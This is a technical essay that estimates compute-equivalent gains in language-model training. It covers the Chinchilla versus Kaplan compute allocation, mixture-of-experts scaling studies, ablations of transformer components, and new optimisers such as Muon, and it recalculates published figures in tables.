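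### The saving for GPT-3 and Gopher

These gains apply to a developer who followed Kaplan's rule to the letter. For a network that somebody actually trained, the known size and amount of text can go straight into the Chinchilla formula. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the steps are as follows (all arithmetic):

1. Training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.
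2. The size term is 406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.061.
3. The data term is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.251.
4. The reducible loss is the sum, 0.312. Four-fifths of it comes from the shortage of text.
5. A well-divided run reaches 0.312 with 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, so the saving is 3.15/1.06, or about 3.0.

The cheaper network would have had about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens.

If GPT-3's developers had applied Kaplan's rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it, they would have trained 513 billion parameters on 102 billion tokens. The size term would have dropped to 0.042, but the data term would have risen to 0.34, for a worse result overall. The optimal split between parameters and tokens could have matched that result with one-eleventh of the compute. GPT-3's actual split was much closer to optimal than the rule's.

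For Gopher, the same steps give a 3.9-fold saving as trained and about a 13-fold saving on Kaplan's line. The next table shows the same calculation for other large networks of the period. The token count for PaLM, a Google model, comes from its published ratio of 1.44 tokens per parameter.

| Network | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter | Saving as trained (arithmetic) |
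|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 778 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 1.2 |

Most of the savings lie between three and four. MT-NLG is the exception because it combined the second-largest network with less text than GPT-3.

### Why Ho and colleagues get two to four times

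Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM. They also say that GPT-3 and PaLM, with 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, were close to the optimum under Kaplan's laws. That is hard to reconcile with the line Gundlach and colleagues use, which puts the optimum at 0.2 tokens per parameter for GPT-3's compute budget.

The likely explanation is that the 2020 paper contains two recipes. Ho and colleagues say that they took a loss formula from each paper and found the division of each budget that minimised it. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, with the constants from their joint fit, is

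L = [(6.4 × 10¹³/N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³/D]^0.103

At GPT-3's budget, this formula is lowest at 171 billion parameters and 308 billion tokens, which is GPT-3 almost exactly. At PaLM's budget it gives 565 billion parameters and 744 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla formula then puts the saving at 3.8, close to the published 4. (These are again arithmetic, and a reconstruction of what Ho and colleagues did.)

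The formula and the power law disagree because the formula is for networks trained until their loss on new text stops improving, while the power law is for runs that stop early to save compute. Kaplan and colleagues warned that choosing the amount of text to avoid overfitting, as the formula allows, is usually not the most efficient use of compute. So 11, or 5.7 with the allowance for batch size, is a fair figure for their explicit advice on compute, but two to four is a better figure for what developers did.

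Epoch AI equates the change to between 8 and 16 months of algorithmic progress. This range follows from the estimate that better methods double effective compute about every eight months, so a twofold gain is worth about 8 months and a fourfold gain about 16. At that rate, an 11-fold gain would be worth about 28 months.

### A later fit to the same experiments

All these savings depend on the constants in the Chinchilla formula, which there is good reason to doubt. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the original data and refitted the formula. Their fit differed substantially from the published one, which did not fit the reconstructed data well. For example, their estimate of the irreducible loss was 1.8 instead of 1.69. This change doesn't directly affect the gain, because the irreducible loss is the same on both sides of the comparison, but changes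 in the other constants do.

The published results are also inconsistent. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, which does not overlap with the 0.462 to 0.534 from their fixed budgets. For Gopher's budget, the formula's printed constants imply a best network of 32 billion parameters, but the paper's text reports 40 billion for the same formula. The method based on training curves gives 67 billion.

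If the data constant were 261 instead of 410.7, with the other constants unchanged, the formula would match the 67 billion. The saving for GPT-3 would then fall from 3.0 to 1.6, the saving for Gopher from 3.9 to 1.9, and the figure for GPT-3 on Kaplan's line from 11 to 4.3. There are other ways to reconcile the numbers, so 1.6 isn't a better estimate than 3.0. But the difference suggests that the saving is uncertain by a factor of about two, even when everyone agrees on what the old method was.

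The rule is better supported than the constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later work reproduced the Chinchilla result and found it robust to sizable perturbations. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiment on two other datasets, one of web text and one of code, they again found that parameters and training data should grow nearly equally.

### Correcting a mistake

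Whether the Chinchilla rule counts as an innovation is debatable. Davidson and colleagues' original definition of compute-equivalent gain assumes a baseline model that already divides its compute as well as possible, so by that standard the rule saves nothing. It produces a gain only if the baseline follows Kaplan's less efficient allocation instead.

The case for counting Chinchilla's scaling rule as an innovation is that developers had been dividing compute between model size and training data less efficiently. Nobody knew the better division in advance, and finding it took hundreds of training runs. An estimate that compares models from 2020 with models from 2023 will include the saving whether or not anyone calls it an innovation.

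Even so, it differs from a new architecture in a way that matters for extrapolation. The saving is limited by how badly developers were dividing their budgets, and once they divide them well there is almost nothing left to gain. Chinchilla was already within a factor of 1.2 of the best division according to its own formula. The gain measured against Kaplan's rule, however, keeps growing without limit as budgets increase. At 10²⁵ FLOP the equation from Gundlach and colleagues gives a 46-fold saving, but that is relative to a rule that nobody would now follow at that budget.

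Achieving this saving in 2020 would also have required more data. A 15-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would have needed four times as much text, and a FLOP count excludes the cost of collecting and filtering it.

The error went unnoticed for two years mainly because it made little difference at the scale of the early experiments. Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla formula give the same network size at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and up to 10²⁰ FLOP the gain from using the Chinchilla formula is at most a factor of 1.2. The loss also changes very little near the best size, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that somewhat larger or smaller networks need only a little extra compute. A researcher who tested the rule at small scale would therefore have found nothing wrong with it. At the budgets where the error wasted a lot of compute, developers could usually train a network only once, so they had no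 second run to compare. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none in between.

### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

Developers now often deliberately train models on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer. The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the aim of training small models on extra tokens as getting the best possible performance within an inference budget.

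The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the ratio of training tokens to parameters for three generations of Meta's small Llama models. The ratio was about 143 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and about 286 for the Llama 2 model of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The Chinchilla formula suggests that a run with a better balance of parameters and data could have reached the same loss with half of that, using about 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens. But a trained model needs roughly 2N FLOP to process each token, so the larger network would use more than three times as much compute to run. The smaller model therefore saves compute overall once users have put about 10 trillion tokens through it. These calculations are very approximate,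 because the formula was fitted to runs of at most 500 billion tokens. With the lower data constant of 261, Llama 3 8B's training compute is over four times the minimum instead of twice, though the break-even point barely changes.

An overtrained model looks like a step backwards when algorithmic progress is measured from training compute alone, because it uses more training compute than necessary for its loss. It makes up for this by saving compute at inference, which the measure leaves out. A statistical fit that includes many overtrained models will therefore tend to understate how much the methods improved.

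## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can therefore give it far more parameters without a proportional increase in training compute. Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, range from less than 2 to more than 20. The studies activated different shares of the experts and held different quantities equal when comparing models, and some extrapolated from small models.

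### How routing works

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. An MoE model replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with sets of experts, each of which is a feed-forward network with its own parameters. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

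1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. A router, which is a small network trained along with the rest, calculates one score for each expert from x.
3. The layer selects the K experts with the highest scores.
4. Only those experts process the token.
5. The layer turns the scores into weights and adds up the weighted outputs.

The output of the layer is

h(x) = Σ gᵢ fᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the K selected experts, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight.

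Step 3 either selects an expert or doesn't, so a tiny change in a score usually makes no difference to the selection, and training can't adjust it directly. Training adjusts it indirectly, through the weights. If an expert's output helps the prediction, training raises its weight and therefore its score. The router may also send most tokens to a few experts, so most designs add a penalty for uneven use.

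Training compute depends on the active parameters, meaning those that process any one token:

C ≈ 6 × N_active × D

Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion (4.7%) are active for each token. Each training token therefore takes about 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, instead of the 6.3 × 10¹² that a dense model of the same total size would need. The compute-equivalent gain is probably smaller than this 21-fold difference, because a dense model of that size would probably perform better.

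### Early models and shrinking gains

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, brought this kind of layer to language modelling. They put up to thousands of experts between LSTM layers and activated only a handful for each example. For very large numbers of experts, they proposed two levels of routing, in which one router picks groups of experts and others pick experts within those groups.

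Researchers soon applied the idea to transformers. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) sent each token to a single expert, although Shazeer and colleagues had suspected that a router needed at least two to learn well. Google reported that it trained seven times faster than T5, a dense model that did about the same amount of arithmetic per token. This figure measures how much longer T5 would have to train to reach the same loss. But training a small model for longer and longer is an inefficient way to lower its loss, and a larger dense model might have reached that loss with less compute. The sevenfold figure therefore probably overstates the gain over the most compute-efficient dense model.

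GLaM, another 2021 Google model, used two experts per token. The same year, Artetxe and colleagues compared dense models with 512-expert MoE models and found that the efficiency gap narrowed as the models grew.

Clark and colleagues studied this narrowing systematically. They trained 168 models of six sizes, with up to 512 experts in each routed layer, and fitted this formula to the loss:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

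N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off when there are very few or very many experts. For the best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was +0.009. Because b is negative, adding experts lowers the loss, but the positive c means that this benefit shrinks as N grows.

The formula also gives the size of the dense model that would match a given MoE model. Because every model was trained on the same 130 billion tokens, the ratio of the two sizes is roughly the ratio of their training compute. The figures below are calculated from the published fit for 128 experts, except the last row, which is the published cut-off.

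| Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Size of equally good dense model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 52 million | 10 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 4.6 billion | 3.6 |
| 100 billion | 7.8 × 10²² | 155 billion | 1.6 |
| 937 billion | 7.3 × 10²³ | 937 billion | 1 |

For the other two routing methods, the gain disappeared at 85 billion and 83 billion active parameters. One of these methods used a fixed rule instead of learning to route. It divided each token's ID number by the number of experts and used the remainder to choose an expert. Even so, it lowered the loss at every size Clark and colleagues tried.

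The fixed amount of text makes this decline hard to interpret. A network with 5 million parameters was trained on 26,000 tokens per parameter, while one with 100 billion would be trained on only 1.3. Clark and colleagues warned that the cut-offs depend heavily on the number of tokens and would probably rise with more training.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of training text and found that MoE models were more efficient than dense ones at every compute budget. They argued that MoE models need longer training to outperform dense ones, so a fixed amount of text puts the largest MoE models at a disadvantage. Their fit gives this explanation little support. The part of the loss due to limited text is 30.8/D^0.147 for MoE models and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense ones, where D is the number of training tokens. The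 MoE term is smaller above about 1,300 tokens, which is far less text than language models are trained on.

The training curves in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) are better evidence. The dense model's loss fell faster at first, and a comparable MoE model caught up only after much more training. Under the paper's fitted rules, the best MoE model at 10²² FLOP trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model.

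### Estimates from two to 20

Based on five earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from MoE at no more than a factor of two, and they use that figure in their reconstructed total. One study of image models found a gain slightly below two, and another study found a substantially smaller gain at equal compute. A third reported a larger gain but did not compare models at equal compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe these estimates as conservative and leave a dedicated scaling study to future work.

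Forethought objects that the gain is probably larger and grows with compute. It cites Krajewski and colleagues, who report a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and Tian and colleagues, who report a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. These estimates differ by nearly a factor of three, and they would differ more at the same compute budget, because both works find that the gain grows with compute and the larger estimate comes from the smaller budget.

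**The share of experts in use** has the largest effect in the work of Tian and colleagues. They trained more than 300 models. When they kept the arithmetic per token constant and added experts, the loss kept falling, down to the lowest share they tried, 0.8%. Their fitted formula for the gain can be written, for experts of nearly the best size, as

gain = (A + 0.016)^−p, where p = 0.0761 × log₁₀ C − 1.025

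A is the share of experts that are active and C is the compute budget. Tian and colleagues do not give the bases of their logarithms, but base 10 for compute and base 2 for the size of the experts reproduce both their sevenfold gain and their best expert size. On that reading, the formula gives these gains:

| Share of experts active | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (such as two of eight) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
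| 7.8% | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 15 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11 | 26 |

A factor of two is therefore a reasonable estimate for a model that uses a quarter of its experts, but too low for one that uses 3%. The last column extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula, which used no more than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

**The size of the experts** matters too. Krajewski and colleagues split each expert into G smaller ones and sent each token to G times as many of them, so the number of active parameters stayed the same. The router can then combine experts more precisely. In their fit, G enters the part of the loss that depends on network size:

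L = 0.47 + (2.1/G^0.58 + 18.1)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

Here N is the total number of parameters. At about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss by as much as doubling the compute would, not counting the compute used for routing. So using experts accounts for a factor of about 10 in the 20-fold gain, and splitting them finely accounts for the remaining factor of two.

Tian and colleagues' results are close to those of Krajewski and colleagues, although Tian and colleagues say the two contradict each other because they found a best expert size, while Krajewski and colleagues found that smaller experts always lowered the loss. Once Krajewski and colleagues included the router's compute, their best granularity was G = 16 at about 10²⁰ FLOP and G = 32 at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Tian and colleagues define granularity differently, and their best value of about 12 corresponds to G = 24. Expert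 size therefore explains little of the gap between the two estimates.

Sparsity doesn't explain much of the difference either. Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser design, with about one expert in 64 active. At that sparsity, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of 5.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, still far below 20.

**Tuning and extrapolation** are the most likely explanations for the rest. Tian and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each budget and each type of model, and criticise Krajewski and colleagues for using the same settings throughout. MoE models did best with larger batches, because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. Shared settings could put either type of model at a disadvantage, so this criticism alone does not show that 20 is too high.

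The extrapolation is a more serious problem. The largest MoE model that Krajewski and colleagues trained had 3.7 billion parameters, of which about 86 million were active by the paper's formulas. It was trained on at most 130 billion tokens, so it used at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP means that an MoE model trained with slightly more compute than their largest would match a dense model trained with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

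They also predict a gain above 40 for budgets over 10²⁵ FLOP. Their published constants and predicted losses give about 28 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although rounding might explain the difference. They predict a loss of 1.37 at that budget, while other researchers estimate the irreducible loss for web text at 1.68 to 2.01. These figures are hard to compare because the tokenizers and texts differ, but a prediction so far below all the estimates is probably unreliable.

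### A direct test of the sevenfold gain

Tian and colleagues tested their formula on a larger model, Ling-mini-beta. Each of its MoE layers has 384 experts, from which the router picks 12 for each token, and one more that is always active. The model has 17.5 billion parameters, about 0.85 billion of them active. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, so training the dense model took about 7.2 times as much compute.

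The two models performed about equally well on average, with the MoE model scoring 45.5 across a range of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. Results on individual benchmarks varied much more. The MoE model led by 75.2 to 68.6 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but trailed by 35.7 to 48.0 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

Tian and colleagues describe the losses inconsistently. In their introduction, they report a lower final loss for the MoE model, but they later write that it nearly matched the dense model, with a difference of about 0.01. By the Chinchilla formula, a difference of 0.01 at this level corresponds to almost a fifth more compute, so the measured gain could be from about 6x to 8.5x.

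The dense model was a fair baseline in how it divided compute between parameters and data. It was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, well above the usual 20, but by the Chinchilla formula this wasted less than 10% of its compute. The MoE model was trained on nearly 1,200 tokens per active parameter and was probably further from its best division. If so, the test understates the MoE model's gain. The gain of about sevenfold at this scale is the best-supported of the large estimates because it comes from comparing two models that were actually trained.

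### Holding the total number of parameters equal

A harder test for an MoE model is whether it can beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters, which may matter to a developer with limited memory. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with about two billion and seven billion parameters.

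Among MoE models with two billion parameters trained with 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best used 20% of its parameters for each token. Its error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model trained with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model trained with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models suggests that a dense model would need about 1.4 times as much compute to match the MoE model.

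Gundlach and colleagues count the study by Li and colleagues among those behind their factor of two. Its test was stricter than a comparison at equal compute, because the MoE model also could not have more parameters than the model it was compared with. Experts are usually used to add parameters, but in this experiment using fewer experts per token made the active network smaller. Li and colleagues therefore found a best active share of about 20%, while Tian and colleagues, who held the arithmetic per token constant, found that a smaller share was always better.

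Even under this restriction, the gain may exceed a factor of two for larger models. The MoE model with seven billion parameters scored higher on 12 of 16 benchmarks than a dense model trained with 1.9 times its compute. But several of the scores were close to chance, so they are weak evidence.

The MoE model with two billion parameters also needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with the same budget. When Li and colleagues reused the dense model's text several times instead of adding more, the loss rose only slightly and the MoE models stayed ahead. The reuse reduced the models' knowledge more, and the seven-billion-parameter model's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, which is no better than chance.

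| Source | What the comparison holds equal | MoE budget (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Training text | 10²¹ | 3.6 (calculated) |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Loss, with each model at its best | 10²⁰ | 20 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | The same, extrapolated | above 10²⁵ | over 40 |
| Tian and colleagues | Loss, with 3.1% of experts active | 10²² | over 7 |
| Li and colleagues | Total parameters and compute | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 (interpolated) |
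| Gundlach and colleagues | Varies (five earlier studies) | | up to 2 |

### How fast the gain grows with compute

The gain from mixture-of-experts models grows only modestly with scale in both of the works Forethought cites, although Forethought calls it strongly scale-dependent. Krajewski and colleagues predict that the gain roughly doubles while compute grows 100,000-fold. Under the formula from Tian and colleagues, it would triple over the same range for a model with 3.1% of its experts active. The fitted lines for LSTMs and transformers diverge much faster, and the gain rises from about eightfold to several hundredfold over seven orders of magnitude.

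If developers divide compute well, the reducible loss in the fit by Krajewski and colleagues falls roughly as C^−0.065 for MoE models and C^−0.063 for dense ones. These exponents are nearly equal, so most of the gain from MoE is a constant factor, and the rest grows with compute. With exponents this close, small errors in the fitted constants could remove that growth or make it several times faster.

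*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Zoph and colleagues as evidence that the benefit of extra experts drops sharply above 256. Tian and colleagues still saw improvement at 256 experts, the most they tried in that experiment.

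Much recent work looks for the best MoE design instead of measuring the gain over a dense model. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws and finds that each omits at least one variable the paper considers relevant, such as active parameters or expert size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a separate law for each degree of expert splitting, then concludes that the law must include the degree of splitting.

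*Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats the division of compute between attention and experts as a major variable, whereas earlier scaling laws mostly treated it as fixed. Tian and colleagues, however, found that the division hardly mattered as long as attention received between 20% and 50% of the compute.

If developers keep finding better designs, a 2026 MoE model will have a larger gain over a dense model than a 2021 MoE model did. An estimate of the gain from MoE therefore depends on the year of the design as well as the training budget.

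### Memory and communication

The hardware has to store every expert, including those a given token does not use. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 2.1 terabytes, while a dense model with the same compute per token would take up about 0.1 terabytes.

MoE models also need much more memory than equally good dense models. According to the formulas of Krajewski and colleagues, an MoE model with one billion active parameters has about 43 billion in total, while the dense model that matches it would have about 3.7 billion. The MoE model needs 19 times less training compute but nearly 12 times as much memory for its parameters. Ling-mini-beta has a better tradeoff, needing about seven times less training compute and 2.9 times as much memory.

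Developers usually spread the experts over many chips, so tokens have to travel to the chip that holds the right expert and back. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, other chips wait. Li and colleagues explain that this also breaks up the large matrix multiplications that chips perform most efficiently, so an MoE model typically reaches a smaller share of the hardware's peak speed. They included the dense model with nearly twice the compute partly to allow for this lower efficiency. If an MoE model ran at half the efficiency of a dense one, a sevenfold saving in FLOP would shrink to a 3.5-fold saving in chip time.

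Very small experts increase this overhead because there are more of them to choose from. When Krajewski and colleagues timed a small model on a graphics processor, splitting each expert into eight worked best. Splitting it into 16 gave a lower loss per token, but the routing time outweighed the benefit. They still measured substantial time savings from moderately fine splitting.

The extra parameters in an MoE model can also slow it down after training. A chip generating text must repeatedly load parameters from its main memory, and an MoE model has more of them to load across a batch of different tokens. Speed can therefore depend more on the total number of parameters than on the FLOP count.

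### The delay before adoption

In 2025, eight years after Shazeer and colleagues' work, Tian and colleagues described MoE as a dominant design for large language models. The change was recent. A month earlier, Li and colleagues had noted that many widely used open models were dense, including Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's first generation, and the Qwen models.

Part of the reason was probably that developers trained models on too little text per parameter before the Chinchilla rule. This put MoE models at a disadvantage because they do best with more text than dense ones. After 2022, developers began to train on far more text, which removed much of the disadvantage. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly, but it fits both the slow start of Ling-mini-beta and the extra tokens that Li and colleagues needed.

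The published evidence also gave developers of very large models reasons to hesitate. Artetxe and colleagues had found a narrowing gap, and Clark and colleagues predicted that the gain would eventually vanish, though they recommended routing for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters and expected their best method to help well beyond that. A developer planning a dense model with hundreds of billions of parameters could still reasonably have expected little benefit from routing.

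The early designs were also less efficient. Most used experts as large as the feed-forward layer they replaced, which is almost never the best size, according to Krajewski and colleagues. They published their work on smaller experts in early 2024, as did DeepSeek's researchers. Developers also needed ways to keep training stable and spread the load evenly across chips. Saving FLOP was of little use to them until they had software that could turn those savings into saved time.

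## Small changes to the transformer and its training

Developers have made many small changes to the transformer since 2017. The best-known ones have compute-equivalent gains ranging from almost nothing to about 1.9 each. Most other proposed changes gave no clear benefit when independent researchers tested them. Together, the adopted changes seem to save less compute than their separate gains suggest, though estimates of the shortfall vary widely.

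### Reverting one part at a time

The separate gains come from the ablations that Gundlach and colleagues ran on a small modern transformer.

The activation function is the curve that a feed-forward layer applies to its numbers. GeLU, the older choice, is a smoothed version of ReLU. SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers from the same input, passes one through a curve and multiplies it by the other, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. Its compute gain over GeLU was a factor of 1.17, after allowing for its extra parameters.

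Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a signal for each token's position. The original design added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's numbers. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, which makes the attention score for two tokens depend on the distance between them. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44 using sequences of only 128 tokens, and they expect the gain to depend on the length of the text. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 1.7 by comparing two published models of different sizes, and an earlier test by other researchers found 1.1 to 1.3.

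Moving normalisation from after each layer to before it gave the largest gain, 1.87. Then switching to RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation that does not subtract the average first, gave 1.09.

AdamW had a gain of 1.67 over stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, while AdamW adjusts each parameter's step according to the usual size of its gradient. The gain depends heavily on the settings. Gundlach and colleagues used a small batch (the set of examples processed before each update) because earlier work had found that this suited SGD. They found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with batches above 128.

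Learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

### Why the gains do not multiply

If the gains were independent, they would multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule together. They got two quite different answers, depending on whether they used fitted scaling laws or the training curves of individual models:

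| Comparison at a loss of 5.3 | Product of separate gains | Combined gain, fitted lines | Combined gain, training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM and modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Their explanation is that old parts fit badly into a new design. A Ford Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Adam is a real example of such an interaction. It makes transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or another simple optimiser.

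Tuning could also explain part of the shortfall. The researchers usually tried three learning rates in the single-part tests, but they tuned the fully reverted transformer as thoroughly as the LSTM. A part that needed an unusual learning rate would therefore look worse when reverted alone.

The two rows of the table are not independent evidence, because the LSTM comparison includes the same four changes. Its product is too high by a factor of 2.7, almost the same as for the transformers alone, so the step from the LSTM to the older transformer does not add to the overestimate.

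The size of the shortfall is also doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their lines to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, but their transformers reach a loss of 5.3 at around 10¹⁵ FLOP. The figure of 1.33 therefore depends on extending the lines below the range they were fitted to, while 2.7 comes from models that reached that loss. If 2.7 is right, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total by only about 30%.

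### Tests at two sizes of nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues instead added changes to a basic model. They trained each version for 50,000 steps with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training models like GPT-2. They calculated each gain from the number of steps needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
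| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Product of the three (calculated) | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The combined gain here is only about 5% below the product of the individual gains. But FlashAttention makes the same calculation as ordinary attention, so this tests the interaction of just two changes, which serve rather different purposes. Other parts could interact more strongly. FlashAttention's gain of 1.06 at the smaller size also gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements.

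The combined gain roughly halved between the two sizes, even though Sanderson and colleagues class the three changes as compute-independent. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training well short of the roughly 600,000 steps the full model needs to converge.

The results for sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, are harder to trust. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the basic model's 3.542, so by the researchers' definition its gain should be above one, but they report 0.964. Earlier in the paper, they estimate a gain of 4.8 to 7 from other researchers' results, partly by treating faster processing as a saving in compute.

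### Most proposed changes do not carry over

The changes above are a biased sample, because developers had already adopted most of them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 proposals in a single codebase. Its baseline model had 223 million parameters. Each version was trained on web text, then tested on language understanding, summarising and question answering. Each was also trained separately on translation.

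Most proposals did not meaningfully improve performance. SwiGLU and RMSNorm were among the exceptions. Most of the changes that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase the researchers were using. A change that works mainly in its inventors' code may depend on undocumented details.

Errors in reimplementing the techniques could also explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. A more serious concern is that the researchers deliberately kept the training settings fixed, so a technique that needed different settings would have looked worse than it was.

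Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They trained the basic model three times from different random starting points to see how much its score varied by chance. On an average of 12 benchmarks, six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the improvements remained after a correction for the number of tests. One of those two then failed to train in all three attempts at three billion parameters.

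The best change, a version of attention called Softpick, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. Zhao and colleagues kept the settings fixed, so some of the other changes might have helped with better tuning.

Their results also show that a compute-equivalent gain based on loss can miss most of the harm a change does to benchmark performance. Two changes to attention raised the loss by only 2.4% and 3.0%, but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 and 6 percentage points.

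### Muon and other new optimisers

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, although most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices (grids of numbers) that work as a unit. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes use of this structure. It updates a matrix as follows:

1. It averages the recent gradients of the matrix into a new matrix, M.
2. In principle, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ says how strongly the update would push along each one.
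3. Muon replaces M with a close approximation of UVᵀ, so that the update pushes about equally in every direction. A short series of matrix multiplications does this without working out U, Σ and V.

A few strong directions therefore can't dominate the update. Muon usually leaves the token table and the output layer to AdamW.

In several early tests, new optimisers were about twice as efficient as AdamW. For example, *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the Muon optimiser with mixture-of-experts models, reports that Muon needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that such results came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. They showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe could make AdamW twice as fast.

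Wen and colleagues then tuned 11 optimisers separately. The best ones, including Muon, all treated matrices as units, but they improved on AdamW by a factor of at most 1.4 for models with about 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. The fitted trend predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters with the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

The decline may come from the settings instead of the optimiser. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) by rules that depend on the network's width. Muon's gain then stayed near 1.4 for models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain vanished quickly as the models grew.

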